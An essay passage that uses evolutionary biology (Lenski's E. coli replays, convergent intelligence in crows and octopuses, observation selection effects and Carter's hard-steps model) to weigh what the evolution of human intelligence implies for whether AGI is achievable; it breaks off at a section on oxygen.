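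The jellyfish's account of history is almost entirely accurate. Its mistake is to treat its own arrival, the most recent event it knows about, as the point of everything that came before. People make the same mistake when they tell the history of life as a story that leads up to humans. The jellyfish had no evidence that history was finished, or of what would come next. One could reply that it was wrong only because something greater was still to come, and that AI may now be the next step up from us, but this reply still assumes that evolution is a series of steps upward.

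Pessimists can also make the mistake of treating evolution as a ladder. Phrases like "got stuck" or "failed to advance" imply that jellyfish were trying to climb. A box jellyfish lives by catching copepods, which gather in the shafts of light between the roots. Good eyesight helps it hunt there without tearing its skin, but abstract reasoning would not help. Selection only ever favored its ancestors for leaving descendants, and by that standard the box jellyfish has succeeded.

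### What one success among many lineages shows

Regardless of the biological details, neither jellyfish argument proves as much as its supporters would like. We cannot infer that a particular lineage will reach intelligence because one lineage did, or that it cannot because most did not.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 lineages begin with simple nerve nets and that 600 million years later one of them has human-level intelligence. That one success shows only that a simple nervous system can have intelligent descendants. An optimist who concludes from it that today's AI will also succeed is reasoning like someone who meets a lottery winner and expects their own ticket to win.

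A pessimist who points to the other 999 and concludes that AI can't succeed makes the opposite error. Ten million years ago, the count would have been 1,000 lineages and no successes, and the same reasoning would have ruled out humans. The 999 lineages show that success is not automatic, but they don't show that any of them was incapable of it, or even that none will succeed later.

The pessimist has a stronger argument based on probability. If we know only that a lineage started with a nerve net, one success among 1,000 such lineages suggests that its chance of reaching human-level intelligence over that period is around 0.1 percent. Someone who knew only that today's AI resembled such a lineage would have to think AGI unlikely.

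But a low chance for each lineage is compatible with a high chance that some lineage succeeds. If each of 1,000 lineages independently has a 0.1 percent chance, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63,

or 63 percent. With 3,000 lineages it is 95 percent, and with only ten it is about 1 percent. An optimist may therefore be right that intelligence was likely to appear somewhere, while a pessimist is right that any particular lineage would almost certainly never have it.

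The same distinction applies to AI. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* suggests picturing AI methods as an "evolutionary tree", with the neural networks of the 1950s near the root, and language models and then chatbots on later branches. The pessimist's figure of 0.1 percent applies to a single branch, so at most it counts against the current-methods claim, that improving today's systems is enough. The reachability claim covers the whole tree, so even if language models keep getting better without ever becoming general, research could still reach AGI on a branch that nobody has started yet.

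How rare intelligence looks also depends on how we count lineages. If biologists divided each of the 1,000 lineages into ten smaller ones, there would be one success among 10,000, and intelligence would look ten times rarer even though the history of life had not changed. The chance per lineage would fall to 0.01 percent, but with ten times as many lineages, the chance of at least one success would still be 63 percent. So the observation that "the vast majority of lineages never became intelligent" is less damaging than it sounds, because its force depends partly on how finely someone divides the tree of life.

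A more serious problem for the pessimist is that lineages aren't interchangeable. Suppose ten of the 1,000 lineages developed large centralized brains, and the one success was among them. The success rate is then one in ten for lineages with large brains and zero for the other 990. Whether AI's chance is closer to 10 percent or to zero depends on which group it resembles, and we can't learn that by counting lineages. We would have to know what made the difference in animals and whether today's AI has anything equivalent.

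Like jellyfish, many of the 990 would also probably not have survived better with more intelligence, so we can learn little from them about systems that companies are deliberately making more capable. The pessimist has better evidence in animals that clearly benefited from intelligence. Crows, octopuses and dolphins all survive by solving problems, yet they too remain far less intelligent than humans, at least so far.

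## How likely human-level intelligence was in the history of life

To judge how likely human intelligence was, biologists can look at how much our evolution depended on accidents and whether other animals became clever independently. They can also rerun evolution, at least in bacteria. These are better evidence than the number of lineages that never became intelligent, which tells us little.

### Contingency and convergence

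In 1964, the paleontologist George Gaylord Simpson argued that we shouldn't expect to find humanlike beings on other planets. Human evolution depended on a very long chain of particular mutations, environments and extinctions, and Simpson thought a different chain would have produced something else.

The best-known version of the argument that human-level intelligence was unlikely to evolve is in Stephen Jay Gould's 1989 book *Wonderful Life*. Gould started from the Burgess Shale, a bed of fossils about 500 million years old (Blount 2011, *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*). He believed these animals had a far greater range of body plans than animals have today, and that a different set of survivors would have had radically different descendants. He imagined rewinding "the tape of life" and playing it again. Even after a million replays, he wrote, "I doubt that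 anything like *Homo sapiens* would ever evolve again" (quoted in *Convergence and parallelism in the evolution of plant metabolism*). Paleontologists have since linked many of the strangest Burgess animals to living groups, so Gould probably exaggerated their variety. His point about survivors still holds if luck decided which animals survived.

The biologist Ernst Mayr thought intelligence unlikely for a different reason: high intelligence has evolved only once, while eyes have evolved independently at least 40 times. We would expect a trait to evolve repeatedly if it helps many animals and evolution can easily produce it. This is a stronger argument than counting the lineages that never evolved intelligence, because it doesn't depend on how finely we divide the tree of life.

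Simon Conway Morris helped restudy the Burgess Shale fossils and came to the opposite conclusion from Gould. Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, calls "something very like a human" an evolutionary inevitability. He argues from convergence, which he takes as a sign that few designs work and that evolution will find them whatever accidents happen. *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression* describes his image for evolution, a drop of water that gravity pulls along a predictable path to the ocean.

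There are many examples of separate lineages evolving similar traits. Frogs in Madagascar and in Asia independently evolved forms that burrow, live in trees or live in fast-flowing streams. Madagascar's poisonous frogs have no counterpart in Asia, but they do in the American tropics. Flight evolved at least twice, and perhaps four times, among the theropods, the group of dinosaurs that includes birds. Some single-celled organisms have an eye with a lens.

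Most of these cases involve close relatives, which start with similar bodies and genes. Conway Morris accepts that nobody yet knows for certain whether the major steps in evolution are equally repeatable. Orgogozo (2015), in *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century*, reports that similar traits in animals, plants and yeasts have often evolved through separate mutations in the same genes. That makes evolution more predictable, but Blount notes that repetition can also result from a shared history that has already ruled out most alternatives.

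According to *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism*, people use "contingency" both for an unlikely event and for an event that depends on an earlier one. The second kind may be quite likely once the earlier event has happened. Human intelligence could have depended on hands, for example, without being improbable, if animals with hands were bound to evolve sooner or later. Gould's argument requires the whole sequence of events to be improbable, and showing that each event depended on the one before doesn't establish that.

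### Lenski's bacteria

In 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski set up a small-scale test of what happens when evolution is replayed. He started 12 populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single ancestral strain and kept them in identical flasks, with a little glucose as food. Every day, the lab moves 1 percent of each population to a fresh flask, where the bacteria go through six to seven generations. Every 500 generations, the lab freezes a sample of each population, which researchers can later revive to restart evolution from that point.

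The 12 populations mostly evolved in parallel. All of them evolved to grow faster on glucose, developed larger cells and lost the ability to feed on the sugar ribose. At least three genes changed in all 12, although most genes that the researchers examined hadn't changed in any. Two populations were large exceptions. One split into two types that coexisted, with one type scavenging nutrients from the other's dead cells. The other population evolved the ability to feed on citrate.

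The flasks contain about 12 times as much citrate as glucose, but *E. coli* normally can't use citrate when oxygen is present because the bacteria can't bring it into the cell. For more than 30,000 generations, none of the populations could use it. By generation 31,500, about 0.5 percent of the bacteria in one population could use citrate weakly. Soon after generation 33,000, their descendants could use it well, and the population grew several times larger.

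The ability to use citrate might have required a very rare mutation that could have happened at any time, or it might have depended on earlier mutations that only this population had. Blount and his colleagues tested the two explanations by reviving bacteria from different points in the population's history and waiting for citrate use to evolve again. If the mutation was merely rare, early and late bacteria should have been equally likely to produce it.

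| Replay | Method | Cultures | New citrate users | Earliest generation that produced one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Flasks, for about 3,700 generations | 72 | 4 | 30,500 |
| Second | Plates with citrate, for 59 days | 340 | 5 | 32,000 |
| Third | Plates with citrate, for 45 days | 2,800 | 8 | 20,000 |

All 17 new citrate users came from bacteria of generation 20,000 or later. The team also tested 8.4 trillion cells of the original strain and found no citrate users. The third replay's result wasn't statistically significant by itself, but the combined results of all three would be very unlikely (p < 0.0001) if early and late bacteria had the same chance of evolving citrate use. So the bacteria's evolutionary history affected that chance, although even the later bacteria very rarely made the change.

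Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012), in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, worked out how the bacteria evolved to use citrate when oxygen is present. *E. coli* already has a gene for a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but the gene is normally silent in those conditions. A mutation duplicated a stretch of DNA and put a copy of this gene next to a genetic switch that is active when oxygen is present. At least two earlier mutations had made the population more likely to evolve citrate use.

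Competition from other mutations also delayed citrate use, according to Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*. They engineered the first step toward citrate use into older bacteria and found that it would probably have helped even the original strain, by about 1 percent. But other mutations improved growth on glucose by more, so their carriers would have driven the first citrate users extinct. Some of the mutations that won then made the first step harmful. It reduced fitness in 11 of 23 later strains, and by more than 20 percent in five of those. Selection had led the bacteria away from a huge supply of food because it favored whatever helped most at the time. After 30 years, only one of the 12 populations could use citrate.

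Conway Morris reasonably replies that the contingency is "genuine, but of only parochial relevance", because most other microbes can use citrate, and *E. coli* in the wild sometimes acquires the ability from plasmids, small pieces of DNA that pass between bacteria. Even if one population never eats the citrate, something else in nature will. The same reply doesn't work for human-level intelligence, because no other lineage has reached it.

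Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, challenged the result in another way. They grew *E. coli* with plenty of citrate and little or nothing else to eat, and left the bacteria in each flask for a week or more instead of a day. This produced 46 separate citrate-using mutants, some from Lenski's own ancestral strain. The first mutations appeared in as few as 12 generations. Van Hofwegen and colleagues concluded that citrate use had been rare only because of Lenski's experimental conditions.

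They go too far in also saying that Lenski's populations disprove Gould's view, since the replays show that history made a difference under those conditions. But their experiments did show that the chance of an innovation depends greatly on how much it helps the organism in its environment. Lenski's bacteria took about 15 years to evolve citrate use when it was a minor advantage, while theirs took weeks when it was nearly the only way to grow.

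It's hard to infer much about the evolution of human intelligence from these bacteria. Citrate use required a few mutations in an asexual microbe living in constant conditions, while human intelligence required far more changes, in animals whose surroundings kept changing. Even for citrate, one success in 12 populations is statistically compatible with a chance per population of anything from about 0.2 to 38 percent. The experiment does show that evolution can be highly repeatable in most respects and still produce the most important innovation only once, so neither Gould nor Conway Morris can settle the question of intelligence by citing a general rule about whether evolution repeats itself.

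### Animals that became clever separately

The best evidence for Conway Morris's side comes from birds. Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor about 300 million years ago, according to *Large-scale network organization in the avian forebrain*. The paper also notes that researchers have found that members of the crow family make new tools, plan for future needs and reason about causes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* compares ravens with great apes, our closest relatives.

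Songbirds and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same size, as *Bird brains* reports from counts by Olkowicz and colleagues. Bird neurons are smaller and more tightly packed, probably because a heavy head would make flying harder. In the forebrain, where much reasoning takes place, parrots and crows have at least as many neurons as some primates with much larger brains, according to *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence*. These counts help answer the old doubt that bird brains were too small to do much.

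A neuron count is only a rough guide to intelligence. *Neural Processes Underlying Tool Use in Humans, Macaques, and Corvids* points out that birds lack the pyramidal neurons whose long extensions connect distant parts of a mammal's brain, so a bird may need more neurons than a mammal for the same computation.

Bird and mammal brains also look very different, since mammals have a layered cortex, while the equivalent part of a bird's brain consists mostly of clusters of neurons. Yet one of these clusters works much like the prefrontal cortex, which mammals use for planning and self-control, according to *Recent developments in parrot cognition*. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* describes another similarity, a pathway between the forebrain and the cerebellum that is greatly enlarged in parrots but not in other birds.

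Birds and mammals appear to have evolved these similar circuits separately rather than inheriting them from a common ancestor. In 2025, a team led by Fernando García-Moreno compared developing brains in chickens, geckos and mice, and found that the neurons in corresponding sensory circuits formed at different times and in different places. *NSF Workshop Report* likewise describes crows as having a very different brain with "very similar circuit concepts".

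But the common ancestor of birds and mammals already had a vertebrate brain with a forebrain, which both groups enlarged. Octopuses are better evidence that intelligence can evolve independently, as Moravec realized, because their last common ancestor with us lived more than half a billion years ago and had at most a very simple brain. An octopus has about 500 million neurons, most of them in its arms, and can solve puzzles and open jars.

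Mammals, birds and octopuses all became good at solving problems, largely independently. This suggests that animal cleverness is fairly likely to evolve somewhere, rather than a fluke, at least on a planet that already has animals with nervous systems.

### Whether nervous systems evolved twice

Nervous systems may have evolved more than once. The evidence comes from comb jellies, which look like jellyfish but belong to a separate group. They split off from the other animals around 700 million years ago, according to Quanta Magazine's *Ctenophores Aren't Just Beautiful. They're Biological Wonders* (2026).

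Comb jellies have nerve cells and sponges don't. If sponges were the first group to branch off from other animals, nerve cells could have evolved just once, after that split. If comb jellies branched off first, either nerve cells evolved twice or the ancestors of sponges had them and lost them. Biologists still disagree about which group was first. In 2023, Darrin Schultz and colleagues compared how genes are grouped on chromosomes and concluded that comb jellies branched off first, but other analyses favor sponges.

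The neuroscientist Leonid Moroz believes that nerve cells evolved twice, partly because comb jellies seem to lack several chemicals, including serotonin, that other animals use to send signals between neurons. But 700 million years is long enough for two branches of one original nervous system to become very different.

Conway Morris considers nervous systems close to inevitable, even if they evolved only once, because most of the parts existed before the first neuron. Sponges have many of the proteins that neurons use to receive signals. The growing tips of bamboo can contain 80 times the concentration of acetylcholine, a chemical neurons use to send signals, that a rat's brain does. Channels that let sodium into a cell, which neurons use to send impulses, evolved separately in bacteria. These parts make the origin of neurons less mysterious, but a lineage can have some of them for a long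 time without evolving a brain, as bamboo has.

If nerve cells did evolve twice, animals like those in the jellyfish argument were easier to produce than people thought. We would learn much less from this about what came afterward, since comb jellies, like jellyfish, never developed anything close to a human brain.

### Language and technology appeared only once

Examples of clever animals are not enough to support Conway Morris's argument, because human-level intelligence includes abilities that no crow or octopus has. People can use language to express almost any thought, and each generation improves on the technology of the last. No other living species has built anything like science or industry. Neanderthals and other extinct humans made sophisticated tools, but they are not an independent case, because they inherited much of their intelligence from recent ancestors they shared with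 us.

Some of humans' apparent uniqueness is unavoidable, because the first species able to ask how likely its intelligence was will always find that it is the only one. Still, complex animals existed for more than 500 million years before humans appeared, and as far as we know none of them developed technology.

An optimist could say that language and technology are a small step beyond what apes and crows do, and that another lineage would eventually have taken it if humans hadn't. A pessimist could say that the step requires a rare combination of traits. Dolphins have large brains and complicated social lives but no hands. Octopuses have dexterous arms, but most live only a year or two and never meet their parents, so they have little opportunity to pass on what they learn. Ravens live much longer and learn from each other, but each has about 2 billion neurons, compared with 86 billion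 in a human.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that technology requires four traits and that each appears in one lineage out of ten. If the traits are independent, only one lineage in 10,000 will have all four. But the traits probably aren't independent. For instance, living in groups may favor larger brains, and larger brains make hands more useful. The combination could then be much more common than one in 10,000, though nobody knows how much more.

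Animals that can solve new problems have evolved several times, and would probably evolve again. We have no comparable evidence that minds that can do mathematics would evolve again, and these are the minds that matter for comparison with AGI.

### Does natural selection favor intelligence?

Intelligence may be rare because its benefits seldom outweigh its drawbacks. Klotz (2026) points out in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* that a human brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's weight but uses about 20 percent of its energy at rest.

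The benefits of a large brain outweigh its drawbacks in some environments. Klotz cites a study by Sol and colleagues that found lower death rates in bird species with relatively large brains, perhaps because they cope better with unfamiliar problems. Klotz also draws on Peter Godfrey-Smith's view that complex nervous systems are useful under particular conditions, such as rapid change, social competition and unpredictable food. In stable, predictable environments, a large brain is wasteful. This would explain why some birds evolved to be clever and jellyfish did not.

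Klotz goes further and doubts that general intelligence is valuable in the long run. Cyanobacteria have existed for at least 2.7 billion years, and horseshoe crabs have existed for more than 450 million years and their bodies have changed little. *Homo sapiens* has existed for only about 300,000 years and already has the means to destroy itself. Klotz argues that mass extinctions don't favor clever species, and that general intelligence may be the only survival strategy that creates existential threats to the species using it.

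A fair comparison would be between *Homo sapiens* and a single species of horseshoe crab, because horseshoe crabs are a whole group of species, many of them extinct. Our own ancestors were also alive 450 million years ago, and the vertebrates they belonged to have survived just as long. Even that comparison would be limited, because humans are too recent for anyone to say how long a generally intelligent species lasts.

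A more basic problem is that natural selection has no foresight, so a trait can spread even if it eventually destroys the species. The human population has grown from perhaps a few hundred thousand 70,000 years ago to more than eight billion. Klotz may be right that intelligence is dangerous, but that would make it less likely to last, not less likely to evolve. Klotz is mainly concerned with whether people should build AGI, and concludes that they have a duty to be cautious.

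Mayr's suspicion that natural selection rarely favors high intelligence is easier to defend, because for most animals the benefits of a slightly larger brain probably wouldn't have outweighed the drawbacks.

### What the biological odds would mean for AI research

Even if biologists agreed on how likely human-level intelligence was to evolve, that probability wouldn't be the probability of AGI. Its relevance to AGI depends on why intelligence was likely or unlikely to evolve.

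If intelligence is rare because its benefits seldom outweigh the extra food it requires, its rarity has almost no bearing on AI, which companies are deliberately making more capable. The citrate experiments show how much a deliberate search can matter. The same strain of bacteria evolved citrate use only once in 30 years, but did so several times in about two months when experimenters selected for it directly. But those experimenters could easily test for citrate use, and the bacteria were only a few mutations away from it. AI researchers have no such easy test for AGI, and nobody knows how many steps remain.

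Intelligence might also be rare because natural selection favors whatever works best at the moment, even over a design with more long-term promise. Researchers can keep working on an idea that isn't useful yet, but they don't always do so. *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (Hannun, 2021) warns that following trends leads researchers to exploit existing models instead of exploring new ones, which could leave them stuck with designs that fall short of greater intelligence. That resembles what happened to Lenski's bacteria. Researchers have a large advantage over the bacteria, though, because they can go back to old papers and code when an approach stops working.

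Some of the difficult steps in evolution may have come long before brains. Single-celled life appeared soon after the Earth cooled, but Hannun puts the appearance of large multicellular organisms roughly 3.5 billion years after the planet formed. If that step was very improbable, it would make intelligent life rare in the universe without making AGI any harder, because engineers don't have to begin with single cells. Language evolved only once, but engineers don't have to reinvent it, because today's language models learn from text that people have already written.

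The pessimist's strongest argument is that human-level intelligence is rare because very few arrangements of matter produce it, and those few are hard to find by any method. That difficulty would affect engineers as well as evolution, although engineers can study a brain that already works. We can't tell from the history of life whether this is the reason, because a trait with large disadvantages would also be rare, even if it were easy to find.

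A high probability would also give optimists about AGI only limited support. If human-level intelligence evolved on nine out of ten planets that have animals, we would know that evolution acting on a whole planet's animals usually produces it within several hundred million years, but we would not know whether a few thousand researchers can build it this century.

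## What we can infer from the fact that we exist

Human-level intelligence evolved on Earth, the only planet whose history we know well. This single success is weaker evidence than it seems that evolution produces intelligence easily, because if intelligence had not evolved here, nobody would be here to notice. This bias is called an observation selection effect, and it arises because evidence comes only from places where observers exist.

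Shulman and Bostrom compare two scenarios. In one, a smooth path of small improvements leads from simple nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life produce human-level intelligence. In the other, evolution needs extraordinary luck to find a workable design, and only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produces intelligence at that level. In both scenarios, every civilization finds that intelligence evolved on its planet. Similarly, a doctor who interviews only people who recovered from a disease will find a recovery rate of 100 percent, however deadly the disease is.

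### The calculation with and without the bias

Suppose that intelligence is either easy, arising on 1 in 10 planets with life, or hard, arising on 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, and that someone starts out thinking these equally likely. Under Bayes' rule, the new odds that intelligence is easy are the old odds multiplied by the probability of the evidence if intelligence is easy and divided by its probability if intelligence is hard.

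If we had picked a living planet at random and found intelligence on it, the ratio would be

10⁻¹ ÷ 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁹⁹⁹,

and we could be practically certain that intelligence is easy. Anyone who treats Earth as a fair sample is implicitly doing this calculation.

But nobody picked Earth at random. Our evidence is that some observers examined their own planet and found that intelligence had evolved there. This was certain under either hypothesis, so the ratio is 1 ÷ 1 and the odds stay even.

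This assumes that the universe is big enough for somebody to evolve somewhere in either case. The observable universe has on the order of 10²⁴ stars. If there were nothing beyond it, odds of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would almost certainly mean no observers at all, and our existence would be overwhelming evidence against odds that low. So the selection effect can easily explain why we exist despite odds of 1 in 10¹⁵, but it can explain our existence despite odds of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ only if the universe is vastly larger than the part we can see. Cosmologists take seriously the idea that it is infinite.

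### Two assumptions about observers

Philosophers disagree about whether "I exist" is really such weak evidence. Shulman and Bostrom compare two assumptions:

- The self-sampling assumption (SSA): you should reason as if you were a random member of your reference class, which is some set of observers such as all humans or all intelligent beings.
- The self-indication assumption (SIA): other things being equal, your existence is a reason to favor hypotheses on which more observers exist. Shulman and Bostrom use it in combination with SSA.

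They explain the difference with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or 1,000 people if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You are one of these people, and you discover that your room is among the first ten. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

| | Chance of heads before you see your room number | Chance of heads afterward |
|---|---|---|
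| SSA | 50% | 99% |
| SIA | 1% | 50% |

Under SSA, you start with a 50 percent credence in heads because the coin is fair. Everyone has a low room number if the coin landed heads, but only 1 percent of people do if it landed tails, so finding that your number is low is strong evidence for heads. Under SIA, you start by thinking tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because it creates 100 times as many people. Your low room number then favors heads by the same factor, which brings you back to 50 percent.

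SSA gives the even odds calculated above, provided the reference class contains only intelligent beings. SIA favors whichever hypothesis implies more beings like us, and there would be 10⁹⁹⁹ times as many if intelligence evolves easily. This is the same answer we got by treating Earth as a random planet, so SIA cancels the selection effect. It also outweighs almost any other evidence. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if biologists had evidence favoring the hypothesis that intelligence is hard to evolve by a factor of a trillion trillion, someone using SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it isn't that hard.

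The details of our situation give less support to the idea that intelligence evolves very easily. SIA counts only observers whose evidence matches ours, and we live on an old planet and see no signs of other civilizations. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, there would be more civilizations but fewer that appeared as late as we did. In *The Great Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) gave that name to whatever stops dead matter from becoming a civilization that spreads visibly through space. SIA favors a filter that comes after intelligence evolves, such as civilizations destroying themselves or being unable to travel between stars, because many observers like us could then exist.

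SIA has some consequences that are hard to believe. If you assign any nonzero probability to the universe containing infinitely many observers like you, SIA implies that you should be certain of it. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, object that SIA would make it hard to refute a theory that every planet has an absurd number of copies on "other planes".

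SSA has problems too. Its answers depend on the reference class, and there is no agreed way to choose one. It also leads to the doomsday argument. If you are a random member of all the humans who will ever live, you are unlikely to be among the very earliest, so there probably won't be vastly more people in the future than there have been so far. Many people find this conclusion as suspicious as SIA's infinite universe, and philosophers have repeatedly proposed SIA as a way to avoid it.

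The disagreement between SIA and SSA is unresolved. If SIA is right, we hardly need biology to conclude that intelligence isn't astronomically hard to evolve. Under SSA, the details of Earth's history matter, and most of the remaining evidence is about them.

### Evidence from outside our own ancestry

Some facts about life on Earth are much less biased evidence, because we would exist to observe the planet whether or not they were true. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of echolocation. Suppose we think it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1 percent or on 100 percent of the planets with observers like us. Humans did not need bats in order to evolve, so finding echolocation here makes the higher figure 100 times as likely as the lower one. By contrast, our ancestors had to have nervous systems, so we would find them in our ancestry even if they were extremely improbable.

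The same reasoning applies to abilities that our ancestors needed and that other lineages evolved separately. Our existence guarantees that learning and problem-solving evolved at least once, but not that they also evolved in octopuses and crows, so the cleverness of those animals is evidence about how easily such abilities evolve.

For example, suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that intelligence is easy and divides the other 50 percent equally among five possible obstacles. If convergent evolution then rules out two of those obstacles, the hard side loses 20 percentage points, and the chance that intelligence is hard falls to 30 out of the remaining 80, or 37.5 percent. These numbers are invented, but the method is sound, and ruling out more obstacles would lower the figure further.

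The separate evolution of intelligence in crows, octopuses and humans can't rule out luck before their lineages split. Some obscure feature they all inherited from their last common ancestor may have been both essential to intelligence and very unlikely to evolve. Eyes evolved separately in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which their common ancestor already had. Intelligence could depend on a shared inheritance in the same way.

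Crow and octopus brains may also work in a way that evolution can't extend to human-level intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom compare them to chess programs, which beat every human at chess but can't easily be adapted to anything else. Because no other living animal has human-level abilities, we can't use convergence to estimate how hard the last stage of evolving them was. Mayr took their absence in other animals as evidence that it was very hard, but this evidence is weaker than he thought. Humans may have driven other human species to extinction, and we now occupy the niche that another tool-using species would need.

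### How hard steps hide their difficulty

The timing of evolution is a different kind of evidence. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the Sun will probably make it too hot for complex life in roughly a billion years, so humans appeared after about 80 percent of the available time had passed.

In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter argued that our late appearance in the Earth's history makes intelligence look improbable. The speed of evolution and the lifetime of a star have no obvious connection, so it would be a coincidence if intelligence typically took about as long to evolve as a star like the Sun lasts. It probably takes either far less time or far more. If it took far less, we should have appeared early. If it takes far more, most planets never produce intelligence, and the few that do must produce it before they become uninhabitable, often late in that period. Since we appeared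 late, Carter concluded that intelligence typically takes far longer to evolve than a star like the Sun lasts.

He supported this with a simple model. A hard step is an evolutionary transition so improbable that its expected waiting time exceeds the time a planet stays habitable. Suppose a planet stays habitable for a time T, and a hard step takes a time a on average, where a is much longer than T. The chance that the step happens in time is then about T/a. If n hard steps are necessary, the chance that they all happen is the product of n such fractions. They must also happen in the right order, which is one of n! equally likely orders (n! is n × (n − 1) × … × 1). The chance of success is therefore about

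Tⁿ ÷ (n! × a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ),

which is proportional to Tⁿ.

For example, if two hard steps each take 100 billion years on average, the chance that both happen on a planet that stays habitable for 5 billion years is about 5² ÷ (2 × 100 × 100), or 1 in 800. Doubling the habitable time makes success about four times as likely.

On the few planets that succeed, the steps happen at practically random moments, like n points dropped onto a line of length T. The points cut the line into n + 1 pieces, so the average gap between steps and the average time left after the last step are both T/(n + 1). This formula doesn't depend on the waiting times. If one of the two steps took a trillion years on average instead of 100 billion, success would be ten times rarer, but the histories of the successful planets would look the same.

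Hanson illustrates this with people who each have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. Nearly all of them fail. The last column gives the average times for the few who succeed.

| Lock | Average time without a deadline (hours) | Average time for those who succeed (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.24 |
| Time left over | – | 0.24 |

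Someone who heard only from successful lock-pickers could not tell that lock 5 is ten times as hard as lock 4. The speed of a step shows that it was easy only if the step was very fast compared with the time available.

The mathematics is widely accepted. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) note that the same model was used in 1953 to explain cancer, and it is now a standard explanation. A cell becomes cancerous only after several mutations, each of which would usually take much longer than a lifetime. About 40 percent of people still get cancer because a body has roughly 30 trillion cells in which the mutations can happen. We do not know whether the major changes in the history of life were also rare accidents with a constant chance of happening.

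### Counting hard steps with Earth's dates

If evolution did work like this, we can estimate the number of hard steps, n, from the time left over. Hanson and colleagues take the Earth's habitable period to be 5.4 billion years, with 1.1 billion still to come. Setting 5.4/(n + 1) equal to 1.1 gives n ≈ 3.9. They also use the gap between the Earth becoming habitable and life appearing, which they estimate at 0.4 billion years, and get n ≈ 12.5. Their middle estimate is at least six. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, argues for five, or six if life began on Mars.

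With five hard steps in 5.4 billion years, the average gap is 0.9 billion years. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, list the five most popular candidates, which fit this surprisingly well:

| Candidate | Average date in the model (billion years ago) | Approximate actual date (billion years ago) |
|---|---|---|
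| Origin of life | 3.4 | 3.7 or earlier |
| Photosynthesis that releases oxygen | 2.5 | before 2.2 |
| Complex cells with a nucleus | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Animals | 0.7 | 0.6 or earlier |
| Humans | 0.2 in the future | now |

The fit is less impressive than it looks. The model predicts that each date will typically be off, randomly, by about the size of a gap, so it would also have fitted much less regular dates. Carter also chose among possible lists of steps partly by how evenly spaced the steps were.

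The model is better at ruling out large numbers of hard steps. If n hard steps are necessary, the chance that a successful planet finishes them within the first 80 percent of its habitable time is 0.8ⁿ. This chance is 21 percent for seven steps, about 1 percent for 20, and about 2 in 10 billion for 100. So human evolution can't have required hundreds of hard steps, even though we could only find ourselves on a planet where every necessary step happened. By similar reasoning, Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step happened in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

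Neither result limits how hard any one step was.

### How rare intelligence might be

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues chose the steps and estimated how hard each one was, whereas earlier work assumed that the steps were hard and estimated how many there were. The main version of their analysis has four steps: the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction, and intelligence with language.

They began by assuming almost nothing about how long each step takes on average, treating every tenfold range of waiting times as equally likely, from about the time bacteria take to divide up to 10¹⁰ billion years. They then updated these estimates using the fossil dates, correcting for the fact that we could only observe a planet where all four steps happened in time.

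Before the update, they gave an 18 percent probability that a planet like Earth has more than a 1 percent chance of completing all four steps. Afterward, this fell to 0.03 percent. They gave a probability of about 89 percent that the chance is below 1 in 10²⁴, which could make us the only intelligent species in the observable universe.

The dates are evidence against fast steps, because a step that took a billion years probably doesn't take ten million on average. But they can't distinguish hard steps from fantastically hard ones, because a step that takes a trillion years on average and one that takes a trillion trillion would leave the same record on a planet where intelligence evolved. The astronomical figures therefore come mostly from the range of average waiting times that the researchers allowed at the start. The researchers acknowledge this and calculate how narrow the range would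 have to be to change the result. With three steps, if the range includes averages above about 40 billion years, the probability that intelligence has a better than 1 in 10 chance of evolving is less than 10 percent.

They consider that limit unreasonably low, because a step may require a particular combination of many changes. If it needs 100 features that each have two possible states, only one of about 10³⁰ combinations works. We would expect evolution to take an extremely long time to find that combination all at once. But selection usually builds things in stages that are each useful, so the argument applies only to steps with no useful intermediate stage, and nobody knows which steps those are.

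Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also describe what would overturn their result. Finding that a step evolved independently a second time would rule out that it is extremely difficult, as it has for multicellular life, which evolved more than 40 times. Older fossils alone would be much weaker evidence. Even if complex cells existed three billion years ago, the average waiting time for them could still be over a trillion years. Accepting SIA would reverse the conclusion.

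### Whether oxygen explains the delay

Mills and colleagues reject Carter's starting point, which was that he could think of no particular reason for intelligence to arrive so late if it was easy to evolve. To people who study the Earth's history, an obvious reason is that conditions on the planet weren't suitable for it earlier.

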